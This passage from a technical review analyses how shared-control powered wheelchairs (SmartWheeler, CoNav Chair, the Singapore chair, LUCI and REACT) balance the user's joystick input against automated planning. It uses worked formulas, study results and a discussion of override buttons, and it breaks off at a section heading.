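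In a 2015 paper, Trautman objects more generally to using one push in two ways. If software infers a goal from the joystick, plans for that goal, and then averages the plan with the same joystick input, it counts the input twice, which Trautman regards as statistically unsound. The objection applies less clearly to SmartWheeler, because its penalty expresses a preference for obeying the user and need not be a second piece of evidence. Still, an accidental push affects the result twice, just as a deliberate one does.

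### What the eight drivers experienced

Ghorbel and colleagues tested the controller with four men and four women from the university community, none of whom had driven SmartWheeler before. Each participant did ten tasks from the Wheelchair Skills Test, including turning on the spot, parking 20 centimetres from a table or wall, and passing through a door one metre wide. They did the tasks with both the collaborative controller and ordinary joystick control, and half the group started with each. The researchers had them answer addition questions while driving to add mental load.

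| Average for the eight drivers | Joystick alone | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability of joystick input | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| Arithmetic answers per minute | 12.7 | 14.8 |
| Share of driving time spent on arithmetic | 87.8% | 94.6% |
| Collisions | 2.25 | 0 |
| Ideal time as a share of actual time | 41.1% | 36.8% |

The first row is a measure of workload. The software predicted each joystick reading from the three before it, on the assumption that a driver under strain moves the stick less predictably. This measure fell for all eight drivers, and all eight answered more questions per minute, although one improved only from 13.15 to 13.19. If the controller had made no difference, the chance of all eight changing in the same direction on one measure would be 1 in 128. Four drivers had no collisions even without assistance, and the other four had 18 between them.

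Effort, measured by joystick inputs, depended partly on practice. People who had trained with the collaborative controller made fewer inputs per minute when using it than people who had trained with the joystick alone. Training made little difference to how many inputs people made in manual driving.

Despite these gains, the drivers mildly preferred manual control. With it, they felt that they had more control and that the chair followed their commands better. In shared control, the chair slowed down whenever a simulation of the current command predicted a collision. The drivers disliked this on easy stretches, but some welcomed it when reversing because they could tell from it how close they were to an obstacle.

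None of these results measures a correction. In a separate demonstration, Ghorbel and colleagues had a user steer towards each of four goals, and SmartWheeler inferred the right one. When they moved all the goals out of the chair's reach, SmartWheeler gave no assistance beyond avoiding collisions. The closest evidence on wrong inferences comes from some drivers who said they wanted the chair to explain its actions, especially when it chose a goal or direction different from their command.

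The unpredictability measure could be useful in a proper test, because a driver who suddenly reverses the stick to reject the left door produces a reading that cannot be predicted from the previous three. If the measure were calculated over a few seconds at the doorway instead of over ten tasks, it might show when a correction started and how long the struggle lasted.

In SmartWheeler's collaborative mode, the user can interrupt a mistake simply by letting go of the joystick, which stops the chair. Ghorbel and colleagues also built a mode in which the chair keeps driving to a goal marked on a map even after the user lets go, and the user intervenes only if necessary. Three people used this mode to pass through a narrow door without a collision, giving about 20 joystick commands per minute.

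### Picking the most probable safe command

Averaging over two doors can produce a command that suits neither. The simplified SmartWheeler drives straight at the wall when it assigns the doors equal probability and the user gives no direction. The real SmartWheeler would rely on its planner to penalize that command. Probabilistic shared control, which Trautman proposed in 2015, instead keeps the left and right options separate and picks one.

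It gives every pair of commands, one for the user and one for the chair, a score made by multiplying three factors:

score = coupling × user model × planner's rating.

The user model expresses how likely it is that the user intends a certain command, given what their hand is doing. The planner's rating is high for commands that are safe and efficient, and close to zero for unsafe ones. The coupling factor rewards agreement between the pair:

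coupling = exp(−(user's command − chair's command)² / (2γ)).

The parameter γ sets how much disagreement the designer will tolerate between the user and the planner. A small γ penalizes any difference heavily, which keeps the chair close to the user's command, while a large γ lets the planner depart further from it. The chair carries out the planner's command from the highest-scoring pair.

In the two-door example, suppose the only safe turns are −1 (fully left) and +1 (fully right), the planner rates the left turn three times as highly as the right, and the joystick reading is exactly what the user wants. With γ = 1 and the stick at 0.5 to the right, the left turn scores 3 × exp(−1.125), or 0.97, and the right turn scores exp(−0.125), or 0.88, so the chair keeps turning fully left. At a deflection of 0.6, the scores are 0.83 and 0.92, and the chair turns fully right.

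In general, the right turn wins when

d > (γ / 2) × ln(planner's preference ratio).

| γ | Required deflection at a ratio of 1.5 | At a ratio of 3 | At a ratio of 10 | Highest ratio that full deflection can match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 55 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 1.15 (impossible) | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.10 (impossible) | 2.30 (impossible) | 2.7 |

With a linear blend at α = 0.3, moving the stick from 0.4 to 0.5 changes the turn from 0.02 left to 0.05 right. By contrast, the probabilistic chair in the example does not respond to any stick movement below 0.55, and then its command changes completely.

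The jump keeps the chair out of the wall, since no stick input produces the halfway path. It also gives a successful correction the full turn immediately, where a blend might give a tenth of it. But a user who can only reach 0.5 gets no turn, and cannot tell from the chair's motion that pushing slightly harder would have been enough. Holding the stick longer doesn't help if the user model uses only the current input. And, as with Carlson and Demiris's winner-takes-all rule, a trembling hand could switch the chosen door back and forth, here by moving between 0.5 and 0.6.

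*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* takes up the relation between the two kinds of optimization. That 2016 paper contrasts methods that minimize an explicit cost with the probabilistic approach, where the joint distribution captures costs and goals implicitly. The conversion is easy in this example. The highest probability is also the lowest negative logarithm, and the coupling factor then becomes a squared penalty with a weight of 1 / (2γ). A γ of 0.5 therefore corresponds to the equal weights in the SmartWheeler example. That allows a comparison of averaging with switching at the same penalty for ignoring the user:

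| Preference for the left door | Required deflection when averaging | When switching |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (1.5 to 1) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 75% (3 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 90% (9 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 99% (99 to 1) | 0.98 | 1.15 (impossible) |

Switching is easier for the user than averaging until the preference reaches about 98%. Above that, full deflection still produces a very slight right turn under averaging but none under switching. The comparison treats a belief about what the user wants as equivalent to a planner's estimate of which way is better. Both have the same numerical role, but only the belief is sure to change as the user keeps pushing.

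The contrast between gradual and sudden yielding depends on how many options the planner sees. Trautman proved that if the planner's rating has a single, bell-shaped peak and the user's command is taken at face value, his method reduces exactly to linear blending. The chair's share is then

α = γ / (γ + variance of the peak).

With γ = 1 and a variance of 1, α is 0.5 and the user can at best stop a full left turn. So separate options lose their advantage if the sensors miss the right-hand door. Trautman acknowledges that the method's viability remains an open question without experiments.

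### From the formula to a wheelchair

Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues implemented the idea as a working controller in 2017 and compared it with a distance-based linear blend. Their planner rates each command by adding three scores, for heading towards the goal, clearance from obstacles and speed. It considers only commands that the chair can reach within the next time step and that don't lead to a collision.

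That restriction makes the jump less abrupt. A chair in a full left turn cannot turn fully right a fraction of a second later, so the planner would have to move through the commands in between. If those lead towards the wall between the doors, the chair might have to slow down or stop before it can change sides. The switching point marks where the rule starts to favour the other door, but the chair takes longer to respond.

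Adding the scores also limits how strongly the planner favors one command over another. Suppose the three scores have equal weights and a left turn has the maximum on all three. If a right turn has the same speed score but half the heading and clearance scores, the ratio of the totals is 3 to 2, and the required deflection at γ = 1 is only 0.2. The ratio can become large only when the user's option has low scores on nearly every measure. Ezeh and colleagues set γ by trial and do not give its value, so the deflection their chair required is unknown.

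The software treated joystick input as exactly what the user wanted. It allowed for error with two other interfaces, a head array (a set of switches in the headrest) and a sip-and-puff device. Both can indicate only eight directions, so the software was designed to assume that the user would accept a range of directions around the one signalled. It allowed the most error for the sip-and-puff device because that is the harder of the two to use.

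This allowance has a cost for corrections. If σ² is the variance of the assumed error, the switching point becomes

d > ((γ + σ²) / 2) × ln(planner's preference ratio).

With γ = 1, a preference ratio of 3 and σ² at 0.5, the required value is 0.82, and a sip that signals a full right turn is enough. With σ² at 1, the required value rises to 1.10 and the same sip fails. A joystick user just below the switching point can push harder, but a sip-and-puff user has no stronger signal to give, and repeating the sip changes nothing because the model has no memory. A higher σ² protects users from their own imprecise input, but it can also prevent them from overturning a wrong choice by the planner. These calculations use invented values and do not describe a fault observed in the experiment.

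Ezeh and colleagues made an exception for driving straight. When they allowed a range of directions for straight commands too, the chair turned much more than users wanted, so the final version treats a straight command as exactly straight.

### Ten people in a simulator

For the comparison, thirteen able-bodied people aged 23 to 30 sat in a stationary wheelchair and drove a simulated one along a corridor with several tight places, across an open space and through a narrow doorway. Each person drove the course once with every combination of three interfaces and three kinds of assistance, after up to ten minutes of practice. Three people could not finish with the sip-and-puff device, and the published results cover the other ten.

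| Average number of collisions | No assistance | Probabilistic | Linear blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-and-puff | 29.0 | 5.4 | 9.4 |
| Head array | 8.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

All four reductions were statistically significant. Neither kind of assistance significantly improved driving with the joystick, probably because these participants could already steer the simulated chair well with it, as Ezeh and colleagues suggest.

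The sip-and-puff averages seem to favour the probabilistic method, but they are uncertain. With linear blending, the standard deviation was 14.1, larger than the average, which suggests that a few people had a great many collisions. Ezeh and colleagues describe the two methods' overall performance as similar. In theory, the probabilistic method should have been as safe as its planner. The researchers attribute the remaining collisions to the planner's map, whose grid squares were about as large as the gaps the chair had to fit through.

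With the head array, linear blending also significantly shortened the distance driven, from 71.9 metres to 65.3, and participants preferred it to both alternatives. They agreed more strongly that they had quickly become skilful with it. Ezeh and colleagues think it may have been easier to learn because it restricted movement less, which would fit with linear blending responding at least a little to every push. For the sip-and-puff device, participants rated the probabilistic method significantly more useful than no assistance, with linear blending in between. Scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, did not differ significantly for any interface.

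The simulated chair's goal, one metre away, moved with the user's signals, so the chair never had a wrong destination to abandon. The experiment therefore tested how well each method compensated for imprecise steering. If two doors are 90 degrees apart and the user switches from pointing at the left one to pointing at the right one, the left door's heading score drops from 1 to 0.5 and the right door's rises from 0.5 to 1. Letting the user's current direction set the goal avoids wrong destinations but doesn't help the user reach a distant one.

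Ezeh's thesis later compared the methods in simulated and real driving with end users. Ezeh concludes that probabilistic shared control gives safer motion for difficult tasks and interfaces that are hard to use.

### Counting the user's signals

The *CoNav Chair*, a newer wheelchair, gives the user's input more weight the more often they intervene. The user picks a destination on a screen, and the chair drives there by model predictive control, which predicts the chair's motion a short way ahead, compares possible sequences of commands, and repeats the calculation as the chair moves. The user can steer with a game controller at any time.

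The optimizer tries to follow a reference path made from two others,

reference = η × user's path + (1 − η) × planned path,

while keeping the chair out of obstacles and avoiding large commands. The user's weight η depends on k, the number of control signals the user has given within a certain time. *Socially-Aware Shared Control Navigation for Assistive Mobile Robots in the Built Environment* (2024) introduced this kind of weight, and both the first *CoNav Chair* paper and its successor print it as 1 − e^k. That is negative whenever the user does anything, so a minus sign is presumably missing. With 1 − e^(−k), one signal gives the user 63% of the weight, two give 86% and three give 95%.

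In the two-door example, the reference path turns right after k signals if the deflection exceeds 1 / (e^k − 1), which is 0.58 for one signal, 0.16 for two and 0.05 for three. A user with weak hands could correct this chair with a few light pushes, which none of the other rules in this section allows.

The papers do not specify what counts as a signal, and the user's share of control depends on it. If the software counts separate pushes, a user who holds the stick steadily to the right stays at a weight of 0.58, while one who taps it repeatedly gains control. If it counts every reading from the controller, at ten readings a second, a spasm lasting 0.3 seconds gives the user 95% of the weight. Either way, the software would treat a tremor that moves the stick beyond its dead zone several times a second as a determined effort to steer.

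The count also doesn't change the destination. Once the user stops steering, η falls and the chair returns to its planned path. A user who chose a place behind the left door and then changed their mind would have to keep signalling or pick a new destination on the screen.

Twenty-one people without impairments tested the chair in a corridor where eight whiteboards and two inflatable figures formed a zigzag course about 25 metres long. Each made two runs in autonomous, shared-control and manual modes. The chair had a total of 158 collisions in autonomous mode because it tended to take the shortest route and cut close to obstacles. It had 18 with shared control, although participants gave joystick input only 14.0% of the time, compared with 61.2% in manual driving. Runs averaged 72.5 seconds with shared control and 92.1 seconds with manual driving.

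These numbers are indirect evidence that the chair yields to small corrections, because the planner was often wrong about where the chair could safely go and people mostly managed to steer it clear. But everyone in the *CoNav Chair* study used manual control first and shared control last, so they had the most practice when they used shared control. Manual driving led to 27 collisions, and the difference from shared control was not statistically significant. Collisions also ended five of the 42 shared-control runs just short of the finish, compared with two in each of the other modes.

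## Chairs that drive a planned path until the user steers off it

The CoNav Chair doesn't infer where its user wants to go, because the user picks the destination on a screen. The Collaborative Wheelchair Assistant, an older design from the National University of Singapore and Imperial College London, follows a stored path to a known destination. (Carlson and Demiris's controller planned short safe paths too, but towards doorways that it had inferred.)

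Even with a destination set, the user may need to correct the chair. If a table blocks the path, the user needs a detour to the same destination. If the user picked the wrong door or has changed their mind, they need a new destination that stays in effect after they stop pushing.

### Recording the path

Before anyone can use the Singapore chair on a new route, a helper walks the chair along it while the chair records the way, as Cowan and colleagues describe. *Development of a New Elastic Path Controller for the Collaborative Wheelchair Assistant* (Zhou, 2010) describes wheel sensors that log the chair's positions and software that fits a smooth curve to them. The designer can adjust the curve by dragging points on the screen, for example to soften a sharp bend. A barcode reader on the chair picks up its position from the surroundings.

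*Design of a collaborative wheelchair with path guidance assistance* (Zeng, Teo and colleagues, 2006) describes a chair that steers while the user decides where to go and controls the speed, including starting and stopping. According to Cowan and colleagues, the intended users find a standard powered wheelchair difficult or impossible to drive but can sense when they need to stop.

A switch or set of buttons selects one of three modes. In free mode, the chair drives like an ordinary powered wheelchair. In constrained mode, it stays on the path and ignores sideways pushes. In elastic mode, the user can push it off the path. Long, Rebsamen and colleagues (2006), in *Development of an elastic path controller*, added this elasticity so that users could detour around obstacles and correct for errors in the chair's estimate of its position.

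### A spring between the chair and its path

In elastic mode, the forward part of a joystick push sets the speed, and the sideways part pushes the chair off its path. The software pulls the chair back like a spring, harder the farther away it is. With α as the chair's share, Zhou's rule becomes

bend away from the path = (1 − α) × d − α × x,

α = ½ × (1 + x² − d²), kept between 0.1 and 0.9.

Here d is the sideways push as a fraction of its maximum, and x is the distance from the path as a fraction of the farthest distance at which a full push can hold the chair. (The full rule also has a damping term.)

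When the chair is on its path, its distance from the path, x, is zero, and even a small push changes its course. As the chair moves away, α rises and the spring pulls harder, until the push and the pull balance at x = d. A half-strength sideways push therefore holds the chair at half the maximum distance, and pushing for longer doesn't move it any farther.

The software ignores sideways pushes below a threshold, because nobody can push a joystick perfectly straight ahead. It also subtracts the threshold from larger pushes. If the threshold were a tenth of full travel, holding the chair at half the maximum distance would take a push of 0.6 of full travel instead of 0.5.

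If the user stops pushing sideways but keeps pushing forward, the chair curves back to its path, and if they let go altogether, it stops. The spring acts over the distance driven, not over time, so a stationary chair doesn't return to the path. A user can steer a metre off the path and stop there for as long as they like, but the spring pulls the chair back towards the path when they next push forward.

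### Changing doors against the spring

In the two-door example, suppose the stored path runs through the left-hand door and the centres of the doors are 1.5 metres apart. The sideways push that the user needs depends on how stiff the spring is:

| Farthest distance a full push can hold | Push for a 30 cm detour | Push to line up with the right-hand door | Displacement from a steady accidental push of 0.1 |
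|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.30 | 1.50 (impossible) | 10 cm |
| 2 m | 0.15 | 0.75 | 20 cm |
| 3 m | 0.10 | 0.50 | 30 cm |
| 12.5 m | 0.02 | 0.12 | 125 cm |

All these values are calculated and ignore the threshold. The last row uses Zhou's example settings for the formula, assuming distances are in metres, and the other rows use invented settings. A stiff spring keeps the chair steady but can make the other door unreachable. With a soft spring, the user can reach it with a light push, but a slight unintended push also takes the chair far off course.

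The longer the user has to hold a push, the more effort it takes. With a maximum of 3 metres, a detour around a bag on the floor might take a push of 0.1 for three seconds, the same effort as holding the stick fully sideways for 0.3 seconds. To use the right-hand door, the user might have to hold a push of 0.5 over the last four metres of the corridor. At half a metre per second, that takes eight seconds and about 13 times the effort.

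The push also has to be accurate. If the user eases off from 0.5 to 0.4, the chair settles 30 centimetres to the left of the doorway's centre, where it would probably hit the door frame. The user has to keep up the effort after the doorway too, because the stored path continues beyond the left-hand door and the chair steers left to rejoin it when the user relaxes. If the doors lead to separate rooms, the user has to watch for the wall between them.

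The user also can't drive straight along the wall from one door to the other, because Zhou's equations fail when the chair faces at right angles to its path. Whenever the chair faces roughly 80 to 100 degrees away from the path, it turns on the spot in a direction that suits the user's push. The chair can still approach the right-hand door at a slant.

The spring can require too much force when an obstacle is large, so Zhou designed a nonlinear version that lets the user move any distance from the path without pushing very hard, and tested it in simulation. This would make steering to a different door less tiring, but the chair would still head back to the old path afterwards.

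The Singapore chair gives the user three ways to make a lasting change of course. They can select another stored path on the screen, if a helper has already recorded one through the right-hand door. They can switch to free mode, which works as an escape input but leaves all the steering to someone who may need guidance. Or they can drive off the path in elastic mode and have the software save the result as a new path, which Zhou suggests for permanent obstacles and for places the old path missed, such as a door. Saving a new path helps on later trips, but the user has to work against the spring the first time.

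Cowan and colleagues describe a related wheelchair that the user controls with brain signals. The user selects a destination through a slow interface and stops the chair in an emergency through a fast one. This arrangement would also suit someone heading for the wrong door, who needs to stop at once but can take longer to choose another destination.

### Trials with the Singapore chair

Zeng, Teo and Burdet tested the chair with three people who had cerebral palsy and two who had a traumatic brain injury (*Is the collaborative wheelchair adapted to Cerebral Palsy and Traumatic Brain Injury*, 2008). All five had previously been judged incapable of independent mobility. None could drive independently at first, but all learned to drive with the chair's help. A journal article on users with these two conditions followed in 2009, according to Imperial College London's *Collaborative wheelchair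 assistant and brain controlled wheelchair*.

A survey table in *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* lists the five participants' ages as 16 to 48. They trained on six driving tasks and then drove a short path with fixed obstacles, over ten sessions. They are among the people for whom shared control matters most, so their success counts for more than a similar result with students would. But driving a set path tested whether guidance helps, and gave them no reason to reject the destination.

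Zhou's test involved five people without disabilities, aged 24 to 33, who had never driven a wheelchair. They drove between tables and through a door 80 centimetres wide, five times in each mode. The average time was 33.7 seconds in free mode, 27.2 in constrained mode and 27.6 in elastic mode. Both guided modes needed significantly less joystick movement than free mode. But everyone drove in free mode first, and joystick movement fell with practice, so part of the improvement in the guided modes probably came from practice.

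### Steering and letting go on the CoNav Chair

The CoNav Chair gives the user's path a weight that grows with the number of recent joystick signals, and it has no spring. Neither *CoNav Chair* nor the earlier paper on its controller describes an override threshold at which the planned path stops affecting the chair's motion. With the corrected formula, the user's weight approaches 1 but never reaches it.

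Unlike the Singapore chair, the CoNav Chair keeps driving when the user releases the joystick, so a user who has selected the wrong door can't pause to think by letting go. The two papers don't give the length of the counting period, so it is unclear how soon the user's last signals stop counting.

*Socially-Aware Shared Control Navigation for Assistive Mobile Robots in the Built Environment* describes a more lasting way to change the route, in which the user can mark a preferred point on the map and the planner favours routes near it. Across ten simulated layouts, its paths deviated from the route the user wanted by an average of 1.10 metres, compared with 4.14 metres for a standard planner.

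If both doors lead to the same room, marking a point at the right-hand door could make the chair use it without further steering. If they lead to different rooms, the user has to select a new destination. Either way, the user makes the lasting correction on a screen, not with the joystick. The paper acknowledges that clicking can distract users in crowded places and increase the risk of a collision.

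### Why little joystick input proves little

In the CoNav Chair's corridor study, participants used the joystick far less often with shared control than with manual control. *CoNav Chair* describes the difference as nearly fourfold, though the averages give a ratio of 4.4. Steering less is valuable in itself for someone whose hand tires quickly.

The 14.0% figure for shared control does not show that the chair was easy to correct. If it is a share of driving time, it comes to about ten seconds of an average run, which could be ten one-second nudges or two five-second struggles. A user who gave up and let the chair take the wrong door would lower the figure further.

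In the constrained mode of Zhou's test, pushing the joystick sideways did nothing, so drivers could not correct the chair's course. They moved the joystick sideways about as little in this mode as in elastic mode, where they could correct it (the difference was not significant, at p = 0.07 with five drivers). They had little reason to steer in either mode, because the stored path already led safely through the door.

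In the CoNav study, people had reason to steer, and the drop in collisions suggests that many of their corrections worked. Shared-control runs took no longer on average than autonomous ones (72.5 seconds against 72.8). But all the corrections were detours around obstacles. Everyone wanted to reach the far end of the corridor, so the chair's return to its planned path after a detour suited them.

Fifteen of the 21 participants preferred shared control, six preferred manual control, and nobody preferred the autonomous mode. On three statements about safety, the median rating was 4 out of 5 for both shared and manual control, but 1 or 2 for autonomous driving. People who had used a joystick or wheelchair before were more likely to prefer manual control, which suggests the result might differ among regular wheelchair users.

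The interviews give more direct evidence about corrections, and it is less favourable. Several participants noticed a delay between moving the joystick and feeling the chair respond. One pushed harder because the chair was slow to react. Another had already adjusted again by the time it responded, and then "it would suddenly jerk too much." The researchers attribute the delay mainly to the wheelchair's hardware.

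The arbitration rule could make such overcorrections worse. Each further signal raises the user's weight, so someone who keeps pushing while waiting for a response also increases the effect of those pushes when the chair reacts. The study did not test this explanation or measure the delay.

A small change to the study would show how much time and steering a change of destination takes. Participants could select the left-hand door, and halfway down the corridor the researchers could tell them to use the right-hand one instead. The chair already records joystick input and its own position, so the researchers could measure the correction time and how long participants had to keep steering afterwards.

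## Safeguarding filters and their override buttons: LUCI and REACT

LUCI is a commercial add-on that equips a standard powered wheelchair with sensors and a computer. The user drives, and LUCI's software limits how fast the chair can move in each direction. The Singapore chair, by contrast, follows a stored path, and the CoNav Chair drives to a destination picked on a screen. Loke and colleagues know of two driver-assistance products on the market that need no changes to the building. Of the two, only LUCI guards against drop-offs, such as kerbs, as well as collisions.

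Loke and colleagues built REACT, research software published in 2026 that runs on top of LUCI. Where LUCI alone would slow the chair to a crawl, REACT steers it in a less obstructed direction. One of the paper's authors works for the company that makes LUCI.

### A limit for each direction

LUCI combines radar, ultrasonic sensors and depth cameras because each type has weaknesses. In Closing The Gap's LUCI-sponsored webinar, *Making Power Wheelchairs Smarter*, an occupational therapist explains that cameras can miss very clean glass and ultrasonic sensors have trouble with curtains. According to Mobility Management's *LUCI Safety Report* (2021), which is LUCI's own account of its product, the software stops the chair and alerts the user if a sensor's data are missing or corrupt.

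The software divides the chair's surroundings into eight zones and the joystick's directions into eight matching ones. Each zone has one limit for forward or backward speed and another for turning. The software recalculates all sixteen limits ten times a second. When the user pushes the stick into a zone, that zone's limits apply.

In the two-door example, let c be the limit on right turns, as a fraction of the full turn rate, and d the user's deflection to the right. The chair's turn is then

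turn = the smaller of d and c.

Nothing pulls the chair left, so any push beyond the dead zone turns it right, unless c is zero, in which case no push does. If c is 0.2, the chair turns at a fifth of the full rate, so the turn takes five times as long as with a full push in manual driving. Pushing harder than 0.2 doesn't turn the chair faster, so a user with weak hands gets the same response as a strong one.

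LUCI's developer documentation page *msgs package* instead describes the limits as percentages that scale the user's command. At 20%, a full push would be reduced to 0.2 and a push of 0.2 to 0.04, which would put weaker users at a disadvantage. Under either description, the user cannot take the chair past the limit by pushing harder.

Closing The Gap describes a chair that stops moving towards an obstacle but can still move if the user steers in another direction. The software already has limits for all eight zones, at most a tenth of a second old, so moving the stick into a clear zone should take effect almost immediately.

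The separate limits for speed and turning can also change the chair's direction. Suppose the user pushes diagonally, asking for 0.7 of full speed forward and 0.7 of a full right turn, and the forward limit is 0.2. If the turn is unrestricted, the resulting command points 74 degrees to the right of straight ahead instead of 45. (This and the other figures for the limits are calculated from the published rule.)

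### When the obstacle is the destination

LUCI does not infer where the user wants to go, so its typical mistake is to treat something the user wants to approach as a hazard. It stops the chair short when the user is trying to push something open with the footplate, drive up to a van's dashboard until the chair touches it, or wedge the chair against another surface for a safe transfer, all examples given by Mobility Management.

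The sensors may be working perfectly in such cases. A bed is a solid object in the chair's way, and only the user's intention makes it safe to touch. Better sensors would not solve this problem, though they could reduce false alarms where no obstacle exists.

The company puts LUCI's false-alarm rate at about 4%, based on driving in a mock home, around its offices, and in and out of accessible vehicles. The home tests included doorways at various angles and pulling up to a bed, a table and a toilet. But Mobility Management defines a false alarm as an experienced user having to override LUCI when there is no valid obstacle. An override to press the chair against a real bed presumably doesn't count, so people who make many transfers may need to override LUCI more often than the 4% suggests.

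LUCI can also slow the chair without stopping it. The software checks the ground about 2.5 metres ahead and reduces the chair to walking speed if the data are unclear. A shiny floor can trigger this. The user can still reach the right-hand door, but later than they wanted.

### Twenty seconds without protection

LUCI's override button is just above the joystick. According to Mobility Management, one press turns off collision avoidance and drop-off protection for 20 seconds, or until the user presses the button again. A blue light blinks while they are off. The company encourages people to use the button and promises that the user can always override LUCI.

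To override the software, the user must realize that it is holding the chair back, press the button, and then push the joystick again. Someone who can use only one hand has to let go of the joystick to press the button. A user who docks at a bed, toilet or table ten times a day would need ten extra presses, or twenty if they restore the protection each time.

When LUCI stops a chair, the chair stays where it is, so the user has time to press the override button. A slow override delays and frustrates the user, but it doesn't take them somewhere they didn't want to go. Carlson and Demiris's chair, by contrast, keeps approaching the doorway it has inferred, even if it's the wrong one, as long as the user pushes forward.

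The greater danger comes after the user presses the button, because the override removes protection in every direction. Someone who uses it to move forward a little while docking at a bed also loses protection against a step behind them. The results of the company's own tests don't apply to a chair in override. In those tests, drop-off protection was more than 99% effective. LUCI always slowed the chair before it reached a stationary object that the sensors had detected, and stopped it completely before contact about 95% of the time, as Mobility Management reports.

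Twenty seconds is also much longer than some manoeuvres need. At half a metre per second, the chair covers the last half metre to a bed in one second, and could travel nearly ten metres without protection in the other 19. At 3.5 miles per hour, the speed of the company's everyday driving tests, it would cover about 31 metres in the full 20 seconds. The same period may be too short for a slow driver, who would have to press the button three times if positioning the chair in a van took a minute.

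Even with protection on, LUCI cannot always stop the chair in time. It doesn't use emergency braking, because a sudden stop could tip the chair or throw the user out. Mobility Management warns that on a slope or at high speed, momentum may carry the chair over a drop-off that the sensors have detected.

### How REACT redirects a push

LUCI's limits can leave a user stuck in front of a door frame, unable to move forward and unsure which way to steer. REACT looks for a nearby direction in which the chair can move. Forty times a second, it does the following:

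1. It splits the user's command into a direction and a size, and looks up the largest command that LUCI allows in that direction.
2. It averages the ten most recent values of that limit.
3. If the user's command is no larger than the average, or the average is above a preset threshold, REACT passes the command on unchanged. LUCI may still reduce it.
4. Otherwise, REACT compares 21 directions spread evenly over a 120-degree cone, centred on the direction the user is pushing.
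5. It gives each direction a score and picks the highest. The chair moves that way with a command of the size the user gave or the limit in the new direction, whichever is smaller.

The threshold in the third step depends on the chair's speed, so REACT engages sooner when the chair is moving fast. The score in the last step is

score = 1.25 × limit − 50 × change of direction,

where the limit runs from 0 to 100 and the change of direction is in radians. (Loke and colleagues print a plus sign before the second term. That would favour directions far from the user's, contrary to their explanation, so a minus sign is presumably missing.)

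Neighbouring directions are 6 degrees apart, and each step away from the user's direction lowers a direction's score by about as much as a 4-point drop in the limit. At the edge of the cone, 60 degrees away, the penalty is 52 points of score, whereas the limit can contribute up to 125. REACT therefore gives more weight to safety than to the user's direction, and Loke and colleagues acknowledge that this can make it redirect the chair more aggressively.

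Suppose the user pushes the stick fully forward to dock at a bed. In this example, where all values are invented, each zone is 45 degrees wide, and the limit is 10 straight ahead and 60 in the zone to the front right. Driving straight scores 12.5. The nearest candidate in the front-right zone is 24 degrees away and scores 54, so the chair turns away from the bed, whereas under LUCI alone it would have crept forward.

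Pushing harder makes this worse. The chair moves off to the right with a command of 0.3 when the stick is at 0.3, and with a command of 0.6 when the stick is at full deflection. Easing off helps, because REACT passes on any command that doesn't exceed the average limit. In this example, the user would have to keep the stick below a tenth of its range, which on Dicianno's joystick means a force between about 0.9 and 1.2 newtons, a narrow band for an unsteady hand. A sip-and-puff user can't ease off, because each signal produces a fixed command.

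One sentence in the paper adds a condition for engagement, that the user's command must be below REACT's threshold. A hard push would then avoid redirection and leave only LUCI's limit in force. But the published algorithm and a later explanation omit this condition.

REACT can also produce what looks like a wrong inference. In the two-door example, the sensors may register the right-hand door's frame as an obstacle while the user is facing it. If the space to the left is clear, the chair may turn left, possibly towards the other door. The cone moves with the stick, so steering farther right changes the options at the next update. But if the only clear direction is still to the left and within the cone, REACT may keep choosing it.

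### A quarter of a second or a whole one

Averaging ten limits prevents a single noisy reading from turning the chair, but it also delays REACT's response. The delay depends on how often REACT stores a limit. If it stores them at its own rate of 40 times a second, ten limits cover 0.25 seconds. If it stores one only when LUCI calculates a new limit, ten times a second, they cover one second.

The paper doesn't give the window in seconds. Its algorithm uses the same time step for the user's command and for the limits, which suggests but doesn't prove that the window is 0.25 seconds. If the window is that short, the ten samples would contain only three or four different LUCI updates, because REACT would read each one several times.

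REACT usually responds before the whole window has passed. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the limit ahead suddenly drops from 80 to 10. The average falls to 45 after five samples, so REACT engages after about 0.13 seconds at the faster rate or 0.5 seconds at the slower one. During that time, LUCI's own limit is already slowing the chair.

When the user steers from a blocked direction into a clear one, the old limits also keep the average low for a moment. With the same numbers in reverse, REACT stays engaged until the sixth sample, after 0.15 or 0.6 seconds. But it scores each direction by its current limit, not by the average, so the chair follows the user's new direction straight away unless another direction is clearly more open. The smoothing should therefore delay unwanted redirection more than it delays a correction. These delays are calculated and exclude any lag in the prototype,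 which ran on a laptop connected to the chair by Wi-Fi.

### Which button to press

A chair with both systems has more than one escape input, and they don't do the same thing.

| Escape input | What it turns off | When assistance returns |
|---|---|---|
| LUCI override | LUCI's protection, and REACT with it | After 20 seconds, or at a second press |
| REACT toggle | REACT only | When the user presses again |
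| REACT opt-out | REACT only | After 30 seconds |
| LUCI's setup tool | LUCI completely | When someone turns it back on |

The 20-second figure comes from the company's 2021 report, and the REACT settings come from Loke and colleagues. According to Mobility Management, the setup tool is for longer periods, such as the wait for a repair.

In the REACT study, each participant chose either the toggle or the opt-out and kept it throughout. The opt-out suits someone who wants REACT most of the time and might forget to turn it back on, while the toggle suits someone who needs more than 30 seconds without it. Forgetting to turn REACT back on is less dangerous than driving with LUCI off, because LUCI still limits the chair near obstacles and drop-offs.

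Choosing the right button may be the harder part. If REACT keeps turning the chair away from a bed, turning REACT off stops the turning, but LUCI may still prevent the chair from touching the bed, in which case the user also needs the LUCI override. Someone who presses the LUCI override first loses all protection, though they may only have wanted to drive straight. A tablet on the chair shows whether REACT is on and which way it is steering, which could help users tell REACT's actions from LUCI's.

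Many people who need this assistance can't reach a small button. Loke and colleagues therefore let participants use external switches, placed where they could press them comfortably. LUCI's dashboard accepts such a switch directly. For REACT, the researchers used game controllers made for people with disabilities. An external switch lets more people use the override, but pressing it still takes an extra movement, and someone with few reliable movements may already need all of them to drive.

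### Four drivers

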